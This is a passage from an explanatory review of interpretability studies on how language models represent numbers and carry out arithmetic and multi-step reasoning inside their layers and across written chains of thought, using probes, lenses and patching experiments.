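These measurements don't show what operations the layers carry out, but the way models represent numbers offers some clues. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that represented each number as a single noisy quantity should make small errors more often than large ones.

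They tested whether the model represents each digit as a point on a circle. A digit t corresponds to the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. Probes trained to find these points recovered every digit of an unseen number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes that treated the whole number as one point on a large circle almost never succeeded. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokeniser had not separated the digits for it.

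An intervention gave weaker support for the digit code. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, and close to it about half the time. Earlier methods for editing the number produced the exact result less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but the model may contain other copies of the number that the intervention leaves unchanged.

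Digit codes still leave the problem of carrying, which seems to involve an approximate quantity. To write one digit of a sum, a model needs to know how much the columns to its right add up to. Wen and colleagues express this as a carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, and there are no further columns, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is 1, the whole-number part of Φ.

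Qwen3-4B made most of its mistakes when Φ was close to a whole number. A model that estimates Φ with a small random error and rounds down would show the same pattern, because it could easily mistake 1.98 for 2.01 but would rarely mistake 1.5 for 2. Of 705 errors at one position, 657 were off by exactly one. Off-by-one errors also fit some of Levy and Geva's observations, because a wrong carry in the tens column makes the total wrong by 10. They don't explain one of the typical errors Levy and Geva list, 633 for 833, which is off by 200.

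Other work also describes models as combining partial results. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that they solve arithmetic digit by digit. Lindsey and others, cited by Baeumel and colleagues, describe parallel pathways for the approximate size of a sum and for its last digit. For 7 × 24, one pathway might indicate a result near 170 and the other a last digit of 8, which together would pick out 168.

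*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes a looser mechanism, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each raise the scores of a set of results. In an invented example, one neuron raises the score of every result between 150 and 180, a second does so for every result that ends in 8, and a third for every multiple of 7. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, and the third puts 168 ahead. This mechanism differs from parallel pathways partly in degree, since a pathway that favours results of about the right size may itself consist of many such neurons.

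A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), looks for these neurons in problems written as symbols, text and code. It trains linear probes at every layer and token position to find where the answer can be decoded, then limits the search to the final token from layer 16 onwards. It selects 2,000 candidate neurons in each layer with a fast approximation to activation patching, then ranks them using activation patching itself, which replaces each neuron's activation with its value from a matched prompt.

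Choosing the layers with a probe carries the usual risk that the probe is doing the arithmetic. That risk is lower here because, within each format, a single probe could recover the answer for all four operations. A probe that only took a weighted sum of two copied numbers would need a positive weight on the second number for addition and a negative one for subtraction, so the same weights could not work for both. It could still succeed if the model had already changed the sign of the second number, but then the model would have done part of the arithmetic.

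### Whether this is reasoning

Models' performance on sums they cannot have memorised is the best evidence that they compute answers from a problem's quantities, and so reason in the sense used here. Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and Levy and Geva point out that there are around 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain. Guessing doesn't explain this accuracy either, because there are hundreds of possible totals. The model's output must therefore depend systematically on the numbers.

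The objection is that rules of thumb aren't a general method, whereas someone who knows how to carry can add five numbers by the same procedure as three. The models seem to get less precise when there are more numbers to add. When Wen and colleagues fitted their model of carrying errors to Qwen3-4B, the estimated noise in Φ rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, an estimate halfway between two whole numbers would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and one closer to either whole number would be wrong much more often.

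This suggests that the models have not learned the method taught in school, but calculation in the sense used here doesn't require it. People also make more mistakes when they add longer lists in their heads. But a model may guess outside the range its rules cover, and we can't tell where that range ends from its accuracy on familiar sums.

Direct arithmetic also tests only part of what a word problem requires. "7 × 24 =" gives the operation as a symbol, but in the pencil problem the model has to infer multiplication from "7 boxes of 24 pencils". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* partly addresses this difference by comparing formats. If the neurons that promote 168 after "7 × 24 =" also do so after the sentence about boxes, the model is probably turning different wordings into the same calculation. If they respond only to the symbols, results from direct arithmetic are weak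 evidence of how the model handles the pencil problem.

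## Do the scores follow the steps of a solution?

An intermediate result can be better evidence of reasoning than a rising score for the final answer, as long as the result appears before the answer and the answer depends on it. A model that solves the pencil problem in two steps should represent 7 × 24 = 168 before it represents 156, and changing its representation of 168 should change its answer.

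### When 168 appears before 156

Suppose the lens ranks 168 first at layer 18 and 156 first at layer 25. A two-step calculation would produce this order, but 168 is also one of the options. The model might have copied it from the list or favoured it as a rough estimate. It might also have left out the returns, treated 168 as the answer, and switched later for an unrelated reason.

The eight-box version of the problem avoids some of this ambiguity. Its product is 192, which is not among the options 144, 156, 168 and 180, so the model can't copy it from the list. If 192 scores highest in the middle layers and 180 or 168, depending on the returns, scores highest later, multiplication becomes a more likely explanation. It would also help to check that 192 outscores other numbers of similar size, since a rough estimate would raise all their scores.

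Even then, the model might not use the product. To test this, researchers could average the vectors from several problems with a product of 192, such as 8 boxes of 24, 12 boxes of 16 and 6 boxes of 32, all with 24 pencils returned, and copy the average into the original problem, which has 12 pencils returned. If the copied vector supplies only the product, the model's output should be 192 − 12 = 180. If it supplies the finished answer, or both the product and the number returned, the output should be 192 − 24 = 168.

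### Intermediate results in short expressions

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Llama 3.2-3B. Their prompts combined three one-digit numbers with two operations, as in 2 + 3 × 3, and some had brackets. They kept the 4,401 of the 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly. At each layer, they checked whether the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens included the intermediate result, which is 9 for 2 + 3 × 3.

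The intermediate result ranked first at some layer in 63.6 per cent of the prompts, always between layers 16 and 27, and only after an MLP update. One would expect this if the model multiplied first and added afterwards, but 9 is also close to the final answer, 11. A model that only roughly estimated the answer's size might score 9 highly for that reason, so it would be useful to know how often 13, which is equally close to 11, ranked as high.

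In the other 36.4 per cent of prompts, the model was right although the intermediate result never ranked first. Either the lens missed it or the model reached the answer without it. Because the researchers left out the prompts the model got wrong, we also can't tell whether it makes more mistakes when the intermediate result is missing.

They also trained linear probes, which predicted the intermediate result well from just after the first layer. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the true values that a prediction accounts for. A probe can reach a high R² even if the model hasn't multiplied anything. If two digits b and c are each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, the weighted sum 5b + 5c − 25 accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in their product, and a probe could compute that sum from copies of the two digits.

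When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set one layer's attention output to zero, the intermediate result appeared less often, with the largest effects at layers 5, 11 and 19 according to the text. This ablation showed that the intermediate result depends on attention, which is unsurprising because attention has to bring the numbers together. It does not show that the final answer depends on the intermediate result. Showing that would require replacing one intermediate value with another.

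In another intervention, the researchers tried to reverse the order of operations by exchanging components of the vectors for the plus and multiplication signs. For 3 + 4 × 5, they aimed to change the answer from 23 to 35. In several examples, the answer did change to the one that the opposite order would give. But they chose the components by how much each raised the score of the wrong answer, so the components might promote that answer without encoding the order of operations.

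### Setting up a word problem and computing it

Solving a word problem requires working out what to calculate before doing the arithmetic. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated these two steps. They asked models for the final number, the expression that produces it, or the value of a given expression. In one version of the task, letters replaced the numbers, so the correct answer was an expression such as x × y/60.

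Without a written chain of thought, the models made fewer errors in setting up GSM8K problems as expressions with letters than in doing the arithmetic. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on the arithmetic across four models, but by only 6.7 on the expressions. The researchers conclude that wrong immediate answers are mostly due to poor arithmetic. The comparison may overstate the models' ability to set up problems, because an expression usually takes more tokens than a number and so gives the model more forward passes. Even so, Llama-3 8B got only 45.7 per cent of the expressions right.

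They then examined single forward passes in the same model on simpler one- and two-step problems. At the last token, the lens showed the operation from around layers 13 and 14 and the numbers from around layers 15 and 16. The MLP at layer 18 seemed to do most of the calculation.

Cheng and colleagues tested this order by patching vectors from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. When they patched layer 13 or 14, the probability of 18 (11 + 7) rose, as expected if the vector supplied addition but not yet the numbers. From layer 15 onward, the probability of 18 fell and the probability of 8 (5 + 3) continued to rise, because the vector now supplied the numbers too.

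In a stronger version of the test, the source problem contained only letters. Patching the vector from a problem with the answer x − y into one that required 5 + 3 eventually switched the model's prediction to 2. The vector could not have carried the answer 2 from a source without numbers, so the model must have applied the copied subtraction to the receiving problem's own numbers. This is close to the definition of mathematical reasoning used here, because the answer changed with both the quantities and the relation between them.

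The experiment is less informative about when the calculation finished, because copying the operation and both numbers has the same effect as copying the answer. Placing the calculation at layer 18 therefore depends on the lens and on patching the MLP's output separately. A curve of answer scores would probably stay flat at layer 14, even though the model had already chosen the right operation by then.

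### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model carries out successive steps in successive layers, problems with more steps should take more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with short stories about families. In a story with two relations, Michael might have a son called John, and John might have a sister named Elizabeth. The model then has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". The longest stories in the main test had ten relations. Every answer was one of 14 single-token words, so the researchers could score the words themselves at each layer, without option letters or differences in answer length.

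In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. However, accuracy here means how often the right word ranked first in the whole vocabulary, and the total probability of all 14 relation words also rose earlier for short stories. These models may therefore have been slower to prepare any answer to a long story, not just the right one.

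Patching gave some further support. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, restored the original vectors at different layers and positions, and measured whether the original prediction returned. In longer stories, information about the relation began to spread to other positions at earlier layers. It also reached the last position at earlier layers, but not in a second set of stories with more varied relations.

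The clearest evidence came from GPT-2 and Pythia models that the researchers trained on the task. When they updated all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, the models solved stories of every length at similar depths. Yet these models also handled stories of 11 to 15 relations, while the models with all weights updated became less accurate. A curve that rises later for harder problems therefore does not indicate a more general method.

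In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found no sign that models use more layers for harder tasks. They compared HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with GSM8K and the AIME competition problems. One of their measures is the layer where updates switch from mostly opposing the existing vector to reinforcing it. Another is the layer where the lens's distribution has moved at least halfway to the final one. The table gives these layers for three of their twelve models.

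| Model | Layers | Updates: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME | Lens: HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 17, 16, 17 | 20, 1, 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 |

The layers are mostly similar across tasks. The obvious exception is the lens reading of layer 1 on GSM8K, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more of their depth either, which suggests that they gain from writing more tokens rather than from more computation in each forward pass.

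The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Curth and colleagues point out that the earlier measures average over many tokens, whereas theirs concern a single answer token. Many words in a written solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is, so an average could hide extra computation at the few difficult tokens. The family stories also control difficulty better, although they contain no arithmetic. At most, the results suggest that some models use somewhat more depth on longer problems.

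### Models trained to reason in hidden vectors

Some models replace written steps with vectors that they feed back into themselves. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examined one such method, CODI, in which a model learns to reproduce the effect of a written chain of thought using a fixed number of hidden steps. The main model had only three layers and took six hidden steps. Its task was to calculate

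s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55, which leaves 5, and the answer s₃ is 21.

The lens detected s₂ throughout the six hidden steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and a linear probe identified it with near certainty. In the patching experiment, the researchers changed x₂, which makes s₂ wrong, then restored vectors from the original run. Restoring the vector just before the hidden steps, after the second layer, brought accuracy back to 100 per cent. Restoring the first hidden step brought it to about 80 per cent, and restoring the second brought it to about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring the later steps had no effect.

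Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the model keeps several usable copies of s₂, which counts against the view that it never uses the copy in the later hidden steps. When the answer position could not attend to any of the hidden steps or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Allowing it to attend to just one of the first four hidden steps restored most of the accuracy. Correcting an early copy also corrects those that follow, while correcting a late one leaves the answer position with several wrong copies.

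On problems with four or more updates, the lens and the probe could usually find only the last one or two intermediate values, even when there were 31 updates. This need not mean that the model failed to follow the steps, because division by 50 makes many earlier values irrelevant. If one input is 10 and the next is 5, any state s becomes

5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6

which always leaves 6. A model can ignore everything before those two inputs and still be right.

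Dividing by a prime number such as 41 prevents this, because every update can then be reversed and earlier values still matter. With prime numbers, accuracy dropped sharply and the late intermediate values were no longer readable. The researchers found the same contrast in a non-arithmetic task where they directly controlled how much information each step discarded. The number of steps in a problem is therefore a poor guide to how many intermediate results a model needs.

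Ordinary language models can also spread a calculation over extra positions if the prompt contains filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the lens to problems that required two intermediate values and their sum. When the model answered correctly, one value appeared early in the filler, the other later, and the sum just before the answer. Without filler, the same values appeared in the same order across the layers at the answer position. With a written chain of thought, each appeared just before the model wrote it. This order is better evidence of a calculation than a final score would be, but the lens alone cannot show that the sum depended on the two values.

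### Cutting a chain of thought short

Researchers can also score the options along a written chain of thought. They let a model finish its reasoning, cut the text off at various points, and make the model answer from what is left. This shows how the scores change across the text rather than across layers. It uses the model's actual output probabilities, so it avoids the distortions of the lens.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning text at every tenth of its length. They tested five open models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42 per cent with no reasoning to 49–73 per cent with all of it. To check whether length or style alone explained the rise, they replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The table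 shows how much each text changed accuracy, compared with no reasoning, across the models and both benchmarks.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The improvement clearly depends on the information the reasoning gives about the question. But these controls do not show whether the text helps the model calculate the answer or already contains it. Shuffled reasoning may still contain a useful number or letter, which could explain why it still helped a little.

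Qwen3-8B also used a command that draws a box around an answer in 27 per cent of its reasoning texts. This made it favour the letter "A", and its accuracy fell between the 90 per cent cut and the full text. The probability of tokens other than the option letters rose at the same point, so a plot of valid-option mass would reveal the problem.

### When the answer is not yet in the text

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to remove cases in which the model could copy the answer. They used school-level word problems and AIME problems in 11 languages, and the models had to write a number instead of choosing an option. If a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the text already contains the answer, their latent reasoning score is

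LRS = ∫ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

The score is the share of problems that the model gets right before the answer appears in the text, averaged over all cutting points. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on the school problems in English and 0.30 in Swahili. It scored 0.06 on the AIME problems in English.

The score can count reasoning as hidden when most of it is written out. Suppose the text of the pencil problem stops after "7 × 24 = 168". The answer, 156, has not appeared yet, so a correct answer raises the score even though the model only has to subtract 12. The researchers conclude that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That conclusion seems too strong, since accuracy without written reasoning was only about 0.2 on the school problems, even in languages such as English and French.

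Liu and colleagues also tried to separate hidden reasoning from memorisation. They found partial memorisation, but concluded that hidden reasoning remained evident in widely used languages and increased with model size. The gap between English and Swahili is harder to interpret. The arithmetic is identical in both languages, so the gap must come from something else, such as how well the model processes the text or whether the English version was in its training data.

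### An available answer and a decision

When researchers stop a model and ask for an answer, they make it do something it was not about to do. After "7 × 24 = 168", the model might subtract 12 only because it has to answer immediately. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) therefore treats its scores as showing "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

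They compared runs on the same question after the same number of tokens, and replayed the stored tokens exactly so that converting them to text and back could not alter the input. They also reported valid-option mass and checked the method on runs that had finished naturally, where its answers matched the models' own in at least 98.3 per cent of cases. This supports the method at the end of the reasoning, but an unfinished run has no natural answer to check against.

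In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have adjustable reasoning effort, lower effort mostly made the models stop sooner, with little sign that they were further ahead while still reasoning. When a low- or medium-effort run finished, its answer was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the answer from a high-effort run at the same length. But when Carlon and colleagues compared runs at 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from questions that only the lower-effort run had finished. Questions that neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points.

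Instructing Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and give an early answer had a different effect. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent, and by 2.7 points even when both runs were unfinished. So the instruction made a correct answer available earlier in the reasoning. That answer was not necessarily final, because the model might have changed it if it had continued.

### Guess, memory or calculation

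Suppose a model has written "7 × 24 = 168" and, when stopped, gives 156 the highest score. It may have guessed from the options, remembered the problem, calculated the answer itself, or subtracted 12 from the product in the text. Three changes would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Source of the early 156 | Problem changed to 24 returned | Written product changed to 178 | Options withheld |
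|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the options | 156 | 156 | No reliable answer |
| Memory of the problem | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Model's own calculation | 144 | 156 | 156 |
| Subtraction from the written product | 144 | 166 | 156 |

For the second change, 166 should be among the options, or the model should be allowed to write any number. A single problem would not be enough to tell the explanations apart, since a guess can change for no good reason, and a model that has memorized the answer to one version may calculate the answer to another. Over many problems, each explanation predicts a different pattern.

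None of these changes shows whether the model had finished the calculation before the researchers stopped it, because a model that had already found 156 would respond in the same way as one that calculated it on request. To tell these apart, researchers could copy vectors averaged over many problems with the answer 180 into the positions before the request for an answer. If the model then answered 180, the state at those positions could determine the answer. If its answer stayed the same, the model might have calculated only when asked, or it might have stored the answer somewhere else.
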